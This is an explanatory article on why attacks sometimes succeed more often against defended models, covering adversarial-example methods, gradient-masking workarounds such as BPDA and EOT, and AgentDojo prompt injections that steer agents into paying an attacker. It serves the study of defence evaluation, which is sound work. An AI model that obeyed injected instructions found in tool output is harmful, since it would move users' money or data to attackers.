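# Why some adversarial attacks succeed more often against defended models than undefended ones, and what this says about defence evaluation

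## What it means for a defended model to be attacked more successfully

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data, and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Two kinds of attack matter here. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, for example so that a vision system mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that a language model will read.

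A defence is a change to a model, or to the software around it, that is meant to make adversarial attacks fail more often. Researchers usually judge a defence by attacking the model with and without it and comparing how often the attacks succeed. In some studies, the attacks succeed more often against the defended model. This may mean that the defence made the model more vulnerable, but it may also result from how the researchers measured the two success rates.

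In the best-known evasion attack, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda. They shifted its pixels by 0.007 on the scale used by GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, which is the size of the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image. GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018). The two pictures look the same to a person. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

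With language models, the target is often an agent, a model that can call tools to do things like read files or send payments. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment with a simulated bank, mailbox, chat service and travel agency. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker cannot talk to the agent but controls some of the text that its tools return, and tries to make it send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attack can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no formal mark to separate them. Fixed code then checks the state of the bank to see whether the money moved.

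### The terms of the comparison

The undefended model is the same model without the defence under test, otherwise trained or deployed the same way. If the defence is a new training method, this is a second network with ordinary training. If the defence is a filter around an agent, it is the agent without the filter.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts are counted. In AgentDojo, the denominator is 629 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. Work on image classifiers more often reports accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it still labels correctly under a given attack.

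Every attack success rate is measured under a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For images, the permitted change is usually limited by a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, meaning that the altered image $x'$ must lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$ (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Under the common $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Threat models for agents have no such numerical limit and instead list the emails, files or web pages that an outsider could plausibly write to.

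In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients, while in a black-box attack, the attacker has access at most to its outputs. An attacker without the weights can still build adversarial examples on a similar model, called the surrogate, and try them on the target. This is a transfer attack, and it often works. A static attack stays the same whatever the defence, while an attacker designs or optimises an adaptive attack against the particular defended system. Carlini and colleagues hold that only adaptive attacks are very informative, and that evaluators should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do.

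### Two attacks and a defence

Both standard image attacks use the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which grows as a model with weights $\theta$ gets worse at assigning input $x$ its true label $y$. They change the input to raise this loss, which training lowers by changing the weights.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

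In FGSM, the attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel, keeps only the direction of the response, and moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$ in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why this crude step works. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels, which is large in an image, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. FGSM is exactly the most damaging change within the budget for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but it is only an approximation for a deep network, since the gradient at the original image $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

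Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and looks again at the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back in. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each pixel. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker may restart it from several random points and keep the best result.

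Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the attack into a defence. Adversarial training, the practice of training a model on attacked inputs, becomes in their hands a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change $\delta$ that does the most damage, while the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights for which even that damage is small. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the clean ones.

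On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training made the network harder to attack, as one would hope. With ordinary training, the network labelled 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% after FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM. Its accuracy was 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried.

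### Why a measured rate is only a lower bound

Neither 95.6% nor 89.3% is the accuracy that the best possible attack would leave. Define a model's true vulnerability $V$ as the success rate of the best attack that the threat model allows. For a classifier $f$ this is the share of test inputs for which some wrongly labelled point exists within the budget:

$$V(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,\exists\, \delta \in \mathcal{S} : f(x+\delta) \neq y\,\big]$$

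For an agent it is the share of cases in which some text that the attacker could have planted would reach the attacker's goal.

An actual attack tries a limited number of candidates on each input. If one works, the input is vulnerable, but if they all fail, an untried candidate might still work. The attack's success rate can therefore be lower than $V$ but never higher.

The shortfall is often large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the same adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 43.9% of test images under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 54.2% under twenty. Only the attacker's effort changed. Debenedetti and colleagues found a larger difference when they tried several versions of one injected message on one agent. The message succeeded in 23.2% of cases when it addressed the user by a wrong name, and in 47.7% when it got both the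 user's and the model's names right. Picking the best of four different messages for each case raised the measured success by another 10%.

In early results from Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM applied directly to an adversarially trained MNIST network caused errors on 17.9% of the attacked images. When the attacked images were built on an undefended network and then transferred to the defended one, the error rate was 19.6%. An attacker with full access to the defended network can also run the transfer attack, so the best white-box attack must succeed at least as often as the best transfer attack. The 17.9% figure therefore underestimates the network's true vulnerability.

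$V$ can be computed exactly for a few small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) write the network as a system of linear constraints, with a binary variable for each unit that could be either on or off. A solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists within the budget. For one MNIST classifier, at a budget of 0.1, they proved that exactly 4.38% of test images were vulnerable. Across the networks they examined, the method also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack. But exact verification soon requires too much computation as networks grow, and there is no comparable calculation for an agent that reads free text. Nearly every published success rate is therefore a lower bound on $V$, and how far it falls below $V$ is unknown.

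Suppose the best possible attack would succeed on 90% of inputs to the undefended model and 60% of inputs to the defended one, so that the defence removes a third of the vulnerability. A researcher's attack succeeds on 40% of inputs to the undefended model and 55% of inputs to the defended one. Both results are valid lower bounds on the success rate of the best possible attack, but the bound is higher for the defended model even though that model is less vulnerable. A reader who takes the results at face value will wrongly conclude that the defence made the model more vulnerable.

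The 55% is the more informative of the two numbers in this invented case, because it shows that the defended model is at least that vulnerable. Any claim that the model resists more than 45% of attacks is therefore false. To prove that the defence did harm, the researcher would have to show that the defended model's vulnerability exceeds the maximum possible for the undefended model. Failed attacks on the undefended model cannot establish that maximum, however many there are.

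### Three readings of the anomaly

Write $m$ for a reported success rate, $g$ for the amount by which the attack fell short of the best one, and $e$ for whatever the counting added or took away. Then $m = V - g + e$. Subtracting the undefended model's figure (subscript $U$) from the defended model's ($D$) gives

$$m_D - m_U = (V_D - V_U) + (g_U - g_D) + (e_D - e_U)$$

When an attack succeeds more often against the defended model, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. Each bracket is a possible explanation, and more than one may apply in the same study.

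If $V_D > V_U$, the defence increased true vulnerability. This is the reading that should worry whoever deployed it.

If $g_U > g_D$, the attack on the undefended model was weaker, relative to what was possible, than the attack on the defended one. This can happen because no attack is strongest against every model, and the one that does best on one model may do much worse on another. A researcher who spends a month fitting an attack to the defended model, then runs an old attack with default settings on the undefended one as a baseline, biases the comparison towards a higher success rate on the defended model. The opposite error also occurs. The popular gradient attacks were developed on standard networks, as Carlini and colleagues note, so one would expect a defence to make them less effective. It often does, for instance through gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless for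 finding adversarial examples that nevertheless exist. This error makes the defence look stronger than it is and hides the anomaly.

If $e_D > e_U$, the rates differ because of what was counted, and the models need not differ at all. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. If every wrong label counts as a success, an "attack" that changes nothing succeeds on 4.8% of images without the defence and 12.7% with it. Both rates are zero if the denominator includes only images the model classified correctly beforehand. Papers differ on which rule they use. For the adversarially trained network under twenty steps of PGD, the choice changes the success rate from 54.2% to about 47.5%.

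Scoring can have the same effect. One of AgentDojo's attacker goals requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. The agent that Debenedetti and colleagues tested often did one of the two, but the check required both, so the recorded success rate was 0%. Giving partial credit would have produced a higher rate. If a language model does the scoring, the injected text may hijack it as well.

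A higher success rate against the defended model may also be due to chance. At a success rate near 25%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points for a sample of 629 independent cases and about 8.5 for a sample of 100. AgentDojo pairs the same user task with several attacker goals, so its cases are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Why a defence can do harm at all

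The anomaly surprises people because they think of a defence as something added, like a second lock on a door. Some defences are like that. One of those in AgentDojo is a separate detector that inspects whatever the agent's tools return and aborts the run if it finds an injection. The agent itself stays as it was. Any attack that gets past the detector would also have worked without it, so for a goal like stealing money the true vulnerability cannot rise, and an anomaly there would have to come from the attack or the counting. (An attacker who merely wants to stop the agent from working is another matter, since setting off the detector does the job.)

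Most defences do not guarantee that a model keeps its existing strengths. Adversarial training produces different weights, and its min-max objective does not require them to preserve what the old ones did well. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case in small networks, which predicted the same class for every image after training against PGD, although ordinary training would have made them accurate classifiers. A defence that rewrites an agent's prompt likewise changes how the agent treats everything it reads.

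An agent's competence can also help the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, plausibly because a weak model fails at the attacker's task even when it follows the injected instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check for this in AgentDojo, which gives the agent the attacker's task openly, as if the user had asked for it, to see whether the agent can do it. Several of the AgentDojo defences made the agent better at its ordinary work. Such a defence could in principle also raise the attacker's success rate, if the gain in skill outweighed the gain in resistance. The most effective defence in AgentDojo, which restricts the agent to the tools its task needs before it reads anything untrusted, cut the rate to 7.5%.

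The clearest evidence that a defence can make a model less robust comes from image classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences by fitting attacks more carefully to each, although nearly all had already been tested against some form of adaptive attack. Most of the defences added no robustness over a baseline model. When that is so, which model has the higher measured attack success rate depends entirely on the attacks used and how successes are counted. Some of the proposals combined a new defence with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either alone, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself. They attribute the loss to the attack used during training. If the new component stops that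 attack from reliably finding adversarial examples, the model doesn't learn to resist the ones it misses.

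## The DEEPSEC benchmark and success rates that cannot be compared

In 2019, Ling, Ji and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks on image classifiers and defences against them, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They re-implemented many published attacks and defences behind a common interface, tested the attacks against the defences, and concluded that all the defences were more or less effective. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, replied that most of these defences offer no robustness against the best known attacks. Several of his objections describe ways a comparison of success rates can go wrong regardless of the defence being tested.

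### Attacks replayed from the undefended model

Ling and colleagues built their adversarial examples on an undefended network, kept the ones that fooled it, and tested each defended network on those images. They called this a white-box test. Carlini points out that a white-box attack has to run with direct access to the defended model, even if the attack takes no account of the defence. DEEPSEC instead measured a transfer attack by someone who never queries the defended model. Carlini compares this to testing the RC2 cipher with the exact mathematical pattern that breaks DES, a different cipher.

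Keeping only the images that fooled the undefended network also makes it impossible to detect a defence that does harm. On those images, the attack's success rate against the undefended network is 100% by construction. No defended network can do worse, so every defence looks either useless or helpful. The test excludes all the images that could reveal harm, which are those where the attack failed without the defence but would have succeeded with it.

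In DEEPSEC, an attack known as LLC, which pushes an image in a single step towards the class that the model considers least likely, fooled the undefended network on 134 of 1,000 images. Ling and colleagues tested only those 134 adversarial images on a network with PGD adversarial training and reported a success rate of 39%, or about 52 images. The attack's success rate over all 1,000 images could be anywhere from 5.2%, if none of the other 866 would have fooled the defended network, to 91.8%, if all of them would have. The rate for the undefended network is 13.4%, so the defended network would be worse if more than 82 of the 866 untried images fooled it. That may be unlikely, since these images failed to fool even the network they were built for. But a defended network with lower clean accuracy would mislabel some of them even without the attack.

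### 39% of 134 images and 16.3% of 1,000

DEEPSEC also includes ILLC, a stronger version of LLC that takes many small steps instead of one. ILLC fooled the undefended network on all 1,000 images, so Ling and colleagues tested all 1,000 altered images on the adversarially trained network, and 163 fooled it. They reported this as 16.3%, beside the 39% for LLC. The one-step attack appears more than twice as strong as the many-step attack, although it had about 52 known successes and the many-step attack had 163. Carlini calls the two percentages fundamentally incomparable.

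This error reversed the order of two attacks, but it can also reverse the order of two models. LLC fooled the undefended network on 134 of 1,000 images (13.4%). Only those 134 were replayed on the defended network, and 52 of them (39%) fooled it. The other 82 fooled only the undefended network. Comparing the two percentages directly would make it look as though adversarial training had nearly tripled the attack's success, but only because their denominators differ.

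### Faulty implementations and averages

A re-implemented attack may be much weaker than the original. Ling and colleagues reported that FGSM, with a budget of 0.3, succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images against their undefended network. Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. Ling and colleagues also reported 82.4% for PGD, while earlier work had found 100%. If a defence cut the success rate of a correct FGSM attack from 66% to 40%, comparing that 40% with the reported baseline of 30.4% would make the defence appear to have raised the success rate.

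Re-implementations of defences can also be flawed. The DEEPSEC version of PGD adversarial training used a smaller network than the method requires, mixed clean images into the training and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. A weaker form of adversarial training outperformed it, contrary to earlier findings. Carlini thinks these departures may be the reason. A poor result for such a network is evidence against the re-implementation, but only weak evidence about the defence as its inventors described it.

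Ling and colleagues also ranked defences by their average performance over all the attacks. Carlini explains that this average represents an attacker who picks one of three norms for the perturbation budget at random, with probabilities of 50%, 5% and 45%, then picks at random one of the attacks designed for that norm. A real attacker would use whichever attack works best. The average success rate can also be higher against a defended model than an undefended one because several weak attacks do slightly better, even when the strongest attack does worse.

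### Sixteen runs of one attack

DEEPSEC gave no error bars. Carlini ran its FGSM implementation 16 times, and the success rates averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. He writes that with so much variation, many of the differences in DEEPSEC's table of attacks would not be statistically significant.

Suppose a defence has no effect, and a researcher runs this attack once on the defended model and once on the undefended one. If both results vary as much as Carlini's did, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $6.8 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 9.6$ points. The attack will do better against the defended model about half the time, and by more than ten points about 15% of the time. Two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points to pass the usual 95% test. Averaging 16 runs on each model would reduce the required difference to just under five points.

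If each run attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images, the choice of images alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A margin of error calculated from the image count, like those in the previous section, would therefore miss most of the variation that Carlini measured, which can be detected only by repeating the whole experiment.

### A larger budget with less success

On MNIST, DEEPSEC reported that an attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with a budget of 0.2. This cannot be true of the best possible attacks, because the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same flat grey. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can then be right on only about one in ten images, because MNIST has ten roughly equally common classes. The best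 attack with a budget of 0.6 must therefore succeed on at least about 90% of images, whatever the defence.

So the fall in success must come from the attack or the way it was measured, and nobody would conclude that larger budgets make a model safer. The same mistake is harder to notice when comparing two models, because we don't know in advance which one should be more vulnerable.

### Accuracy that the defence had already lost

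A comparison can mislead if the defence lowers clean accuracy, even when the attack and the images are the same. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences against black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. For each attack, they subtracted the undefended model's accuracy on attacked images from the defended model's. They wrote that the difference should at least not be negative, but it was negative in many of their results.

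BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) has the largest negative numbers on CIFAR-10. This defence applies a random selection of distortions, such as compression, swirling and added noise, to each image before classifying it. BaRT-10 is the version with the most distortions. Mahmood and colleagues ran transfer attacks on it from a surrogate trained on the original training data. Some of these used PGD, and others used the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest change that will fool a given network. The table converts their differences back into accuracies.

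| CIFAR-10 images | Undefended model | BaRT-10 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.8% | 48.7% | −44.1 |
| C&W transfer attack | 92.3% | 46.6% | −45.7 |
| PGD transfer attack | 45.5% | 41.4% | −4.1 |

If every wrong label counts as a success, the C&W attack succeeded on 7.7% of images without the BaRT-10 defence and 53.4% with it, a difference of 45.7 points. But the attack had almost no effect on either model. BaRT-10 lowered accuracy by 44.1 points even without an attack, which accounts for all but 1.6 points of the difference.

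Those 1.6 points are too few to show that the defence did harm. BaRT's distortions are random, and Mahmood and colleagues note that its clean accuracy can vary by a few points between evaluations. They also do not say how they chose the images they attacked, and that choice could reverse the sign of the difference. In another of their C&W tests, the undefended model labelled 99.5% of the attacked images correctly, although its clean accuracy was 92.8%. That would be very unlikely with images drawn at random from the test set, so they probably attacked mainly images that the undefended model had got right. If they did the same here, the undefended model started from 100%. BaRT-10, with an overall accuracy of 48.7%, can have started from no more than 52.5% on such images. The attack would then have narrowed a gap of at least 47.5 points.

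Results for BaRT-10 also depend on how well the attack works. When the attacker could train a surrogate on all the training data, labelled by querying the defended model, BaRT-10 did 40.5 points worse than the undefended model under C&W but 11.8 points better under PGD. If an attack is weak, both models stay near their clean accuracy, so the difference between them is mostly the clean accuracy lost by adding the defence. A strong attack lowers the undefended model's accuracy enough for the defence to make up for that loss.

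### When the choice of denominator decides the sign

Whether a defence appears to raise or lower an attack's success rate can depend on which images are counted. In an invented example, an undefended model has 95% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy under some attack, while the defended model has 80% and 40%. If every wrong label counts as a success, the attack's success rate rises from 55% to 60% with the defence. If only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack count, and images it got wrong stay wrong under attack, the rate falls from 52.6% (50 of 95) to 50% (40 of 80).

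With clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$, the two success rates are

$$1 - r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{c-r}{c} = 1 - \frac{r}{c}$$

The rules disagree whenever the defence lowers robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by a larger proportion, as BaRT-10 does under the PGD transfer attack. If every wrong label counts as a success, the success rate rises from 54.5% without the defence to 58.6% with it. But the share of correct labels that the attack made wrong falls from about 51% to 15%, if the attacked images were typical of the test set. If the undefended model had classified them all correctly before the attack, the share falls from 54.5% to at most about 21%.

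Both rules are valid, but for different purposes. Someone deciding whether to deploy BaRT-10 should care that it mislabels more than half of all images, attacked or not, which the second rule does not show. A researcher asking whether the defence made the model easier to attack should exclude errors that were there before the attack.

The second rule also has a weakness, because it judges each model on a different set of images. In the invented example, suppose the undefended model correctly labels all 80 images that the defended model does, plus 15 others. The attack on the undefended model may have succeeded on all of those 15 or on none of them. Its success rate on the 80 shared images could therefore be anywhere from 43.8% to 62.5%, compared with 50% against the defended model. Clean and robust accuracy are not enough to determine which model the attack affected more. A researcher also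 needs the result for each image, to compare the models on the images that both labelled correctly.

### Negative results that clean accuracy cannot explain

Two other defences in *Beware the Black-Box* were less accurate under attack than the undefended model, by far more than their clean accuracy can explain. ADP trains several networks together to make different mistakes. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.5 points higher than the undefended model's, but its accuracy under PGD was 23.4 points lower when the attacker had 75% of the training data and could query the target. k-WTA, which replaces the network's activation functions with discontinuous ones, was 5.3 points less accurate than the undefended model on clean images and 28.3 points less accurate under the same attack. Mahmood and colleagues say they have no adequate explanation for ADP's result. For k-WTA they point to the small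 loss of clean accuracy, but that accounts for less than a fifth of the gap.

A more likely cause is how well the attack fitted each model. In the simpler transfer attack, where the surrogate was trained on the original labels rather than the target's outputs, ADP and k-WTA both did about three points better than the undefended model under PGD. When the attacker had all the training data and could also query the target, accuracy under PGD fell from 48.5% to 22.6% for ADP, but only from 45.5% to 37.4% for the undefended model. Querying the target therefore helped the attacker much more against ADP. This might mean that ADP is easier to copy, which would be a weakness against this kind of attacker. It does not show that the best black-box attack would do better against ADP than against the undefended model.

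One entry looks like a mistake. On Fashion-MNIST, k-WTA's clean accuracy is 0.5 points below the undefended model's in every table but one. In that table, where the attacker has a quarter of the data, it is 85.2 points below, which would leave k-WTA with a clean accuracy of 8.4%. The same row implies that k-WTA correctly labelled 51.6% of images under C&W, and an attack should not make a classifier six times as accurate. The row also contains an apparent anomaly of 41.1 points under C&W, while k-WTA is within five points of the undefended model under that attack in every other Fashion-MNIST table. A faulty run or a copying error explains these figures much better than a defence that fails only when the attacker has exactly that much data.

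### Errors by an automated judge

A classifier's label can be checked against the true one. With a language model, someone often has to decide whether a piece of text achieves the attacker's goal, and researchers may give this job to another language model, the judge. Suppose the attack really succeeds in a share $p$ of cases. The judge recognises a share $s$ of the real successes and wrongly counts a share $h$ of the failures as successes. The measured rate is then

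$$m = s\,p + h\,(1-p)$$

If $s$ and $h$ are the same for both models, the measured difference is

$$m_D - m_U = (s-h)\,(p_D - p_U)$$

As long as the judge is more likely to report a success when the attack succeeded than when it failed, $s - h$ is positive. The judge's errors then make the difference between the models look smaller but cannot reverse its sign. Apart from chance, an inaccurate judge can therefore make a helpful defence look harmful only if its error rates differ between the two models.

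A defence can easily cause this, because it changes what the model writes. A defended agent might quote a malicious instruction to warn the user about it, and the judge might count the quotation as a successful attack. Suppose, in another invented example, that a defence cuts the real success rate from 30% to 25%. The judge recognises 95% of real successes on both models, but counts 2% of failures as successes on the undefended model and 10% on the defended one. The measured success rate rises from 29.9% to 31.3%.

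Checking the judge against human labels on the undefended model alone would not uncover the error. A researcher would have to label a sample of outputs from each model, estimate $s$ and $h$ separately, and solve for the real rate:

$$p = \frac{m-h}{s-h}$$

In the invented example, this correction recovers the 30% and the 25%. When the sample of human labels is small, the estimates of $s$ and $h$ are uncertain, and so are the corrected rates. When the attacker's goal is a specific action, a fixed check like AgentDojo's makes a judge unnecessary.

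## Gradient masking in private training and test-time defences

Comparing attack success rates between two models can mislead, even when successes are counted the same way, if the attack works properly on only one of them. FGSM and PGD rely on the gradient, so they fail when it is zero, random or misleading, even if adversarial examples lie well within the perturbation budget. This problem, called gradient masking, can leave an attack's success rate tens of percentage points below that of the best possible attack.

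### How a defence breaks the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can deprive an attacker of useful gradients, and a workaround for each.

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the brightness to 0.67 does not change the row, so the derivative is zero, even though a slightly larger increase would turn the seventh digit into a one.

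The workaround is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the image through the real defence to get the model's output, but uses a smooth substitute for the broken step when calculating backwards from the loss to the pixels. Many defences put a preprocessor $g$ in front of a classifier $f$ and return an image close to the original. The simplest substitute for such a $g$ is a function that changes nothing, which gives

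$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Using the substitute to compute gradients makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. The attacker still has to use the real defence in the forward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute there too, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

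Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time, for example by switching off some of the network's units at random. A gradient calculated for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker can instead average the gradient over many draws $t$ from the defence's distribution $T$, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

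Stochastic activation pruning defends a network by randomly switching off units. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over ten random draws per step and repaired a division by numbers close to zero. Their attack reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long loop before it classifies anything, such as a search for a more natural-looking version of the image. Differentiating through the loop multiplies one factor per step. Fifty steps that each halve the gradient shrink it by a factor of about $10^{15}$, while fifty that each multiply it by 1.5 make it more than 600 million times larger. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by reparameterisation. This means writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where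 $h$ produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and searching over $z$ instead of over pixels.

Defense-GAN replaces each input with the nearest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues used reparameterisation to find adversarial examples among the network's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The defence's actual search for the nearest image was imprecise and altered these examples enough to make them fail, so the team switched to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

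Athalye and colleagues tested their attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Each defence's designers claimed it withstood white-box attacks but had not proved this mathematically. Seven of the defences relied on broken gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on broken gradients.

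### The symptoms, and a network without most of them

Gradient masking tends to produce results that would be impossible if the attacks were optimal. A black-box attack may succeed more often than a white-box one, or a one-step attack more often than a multi-step one. Success may stop rising as the perturbation limit grows, or stay below 100% even with no limit. Random sampling within the limit may also find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

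*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports an extreme case in a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples. The network correctly labelled 71.0% of clean images, 77.0% of images attacked by FGSM with a budget of 8/255, and 88.5% with a budget of 16/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was 0%. Training, rather than anything in the network's design, had changed the loss so that it rises steeply very close to the image and then falls again, which misdirects a one-step attack.

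A network can mask its gradients without showing the best-known symptom, which is that black-box attacks succeed more often than gradient attacks. Gomes also tested a network trained with limits on the size of its weight updates. PGD reduced its accuracy to 11.5%, while a black-box attack reduced it only to 41.0%. But AutoAttack, a widely used suite of gradient and black-box attacks, reduced it to 0%.

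Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) give an extreme example of gradient masking in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and gave the front end at most one pass of adversarial training with a tiny learning rate. The front end is fully differentiable, with no randomness and no long loops. It also has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that engineers normally add to help gradients flow.

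On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier's accuracy under PGD was 0%. With the front end it was 88%, compared with 91% on clean images. Even the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, including one that its inventors had presented as resistant to masking, left accuracy at 75%. Boytsov and colleagues then used a form of BPDA. Since the front end barely changes the image, they took the gradient of the classifier alone, and accuracy fell to 0%. The black-box attack Square left accuracy at about 1% with or without the front end, so the 88-point improvement under PGD corresponded to practically no gain in robustness.

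In that experiment, the strong black-box result exposes the masking. Boytsov and colleagues removed this clue by training three such models and picking one at random for each query. Accuracy was then 74% under Square and 89% under PGD, but 3% under BPDA. The randomness defeats Square even without the front ends, since three ordinary classifiers picked at random kept 76% accuracy under Square but only 2% under PGD. An evaluator who ran only Square and PGD on the full defence would get roughly similar results, both overestimating its accuracy under attack by more than 70 points.

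### Masking on the defended model hides harm

Gradient masking usually affects the defended model, because the defence breaks the gradient. It therefore normally hides a higher attack success rate against the defended model rather than causing it, and can even make a defence that increases vulnerability appear to protect the model.

Thermometer encoding is a clear example of gradient masking. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, under a white-box attack they had designed for the encoded images. Adversarial training alone reaches about 50%, so the encoding seemed to add 30 points. Athalye and colleagues then lowered the accuracy to 67% with adversarial examples transferred from an adversarially trained network without the encoding. The white-box attack should have done at least as well, since it had access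 to the defended model itself. With BPDA, they lowered the accuracy to 30%.

If every wrong label counts as a success, the attack succeeded on 70% of images with the encoding and about 50% without it. This anomaly appeared only after researchers improved the attack on the defended model. Athalye and colleagues blame the weak attack used in training, as Tramèr and colleagues later did for similar combinations. An anomaly that remains after researchers correct for gradient masking in the defended model is better evidence that the defence does harm than one found with standard attacks, provided that they attacked the undefended model with equal care.

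### A confident undefended model can mask its own gradient

Gradient masking causes attacks to succeed more often against the defended model when it affects the undefended model more. The standard loss function can cause this even when nobody designed the model to mask gradients.

A classifier calculates a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$ and converts the logits into probabilities:

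$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Its derivative with respect to a wrong class's logit is $p_k$, and with respect to the true class's logit it is $p_y - 1$. Because the probabilities add up to one, $p_y - 1$ equals minus the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \,\big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

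Moving the image in the direction of each bracket helps the attacker by raising the logit of class $k$ relative to the true class's. But each bracket is multiplied by $p_k$, the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. If the true class's logit exceeds $z_k$ by a margin $M$, then $p_k$ is at most $e^{-M}$, so a very confident model has a very small gradient.

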